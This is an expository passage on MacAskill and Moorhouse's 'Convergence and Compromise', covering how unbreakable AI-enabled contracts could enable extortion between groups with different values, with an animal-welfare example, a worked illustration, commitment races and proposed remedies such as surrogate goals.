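In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider threats in a future where groups with different values control vast resources and superintelligent AI helps them make "iron-clad contracts". Such groups could gain a great deal by trading. If most people wanted a pleasant human civilisation in our galaxy and a minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible elsewhere, each group could get nearly everything it wanted.

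But if contracts can be made unbreakable, threats might be too. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can promise to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he agrees, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob may think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

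Alice's threat is closer to a device that harms only the rival than to Kahn's machine. She does not care about the animals, so she would lose only the resources used to carry it out, and she needs less commitment to make Bob believe her. Groups with very different values could often hurt each other this way with little loss to themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

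Threats that somebody does carry out could do much more damage than their share of resources suggests. Suppose 99 per cent of all resources go to good uses and 1 per cent to carrying out threats. If a unit of resources spent on harm does 100 times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, the total is

99 − 1 × 100 = −1,

so the future is slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not give these numbers, but they argue that even a small share could ruin the future on views that give bad things much more weight than good ones. If executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources, they think a mostly great future is likely only on one kind of view they consider. On that view, there is a limit to how good the future can be, good and bad things count towards a single total, and bad things do not weigh very heavily. On the other views, such a future is uncertain or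 unlikely.

This argument depends heavily on how often groups would make threats and carry them out, which nobody knows. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied the subject closely and that little has been published on it, partly because researchers worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely. Perfectly informed groups with unbreakable contracts might make few threats that fail, since a failed threat wastes resources. Commitment races are a reason to doubt this, because groups could bind themselves before they knew enough about each other.

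MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. Surrogate goals might help, since a failed threat would then waste resources without creating any suffering. A legal system that banned threats would do more, but they are not sure that all the groups would accept one or that it would last. A group that expected to gain from threats would want something in return for giving them up.
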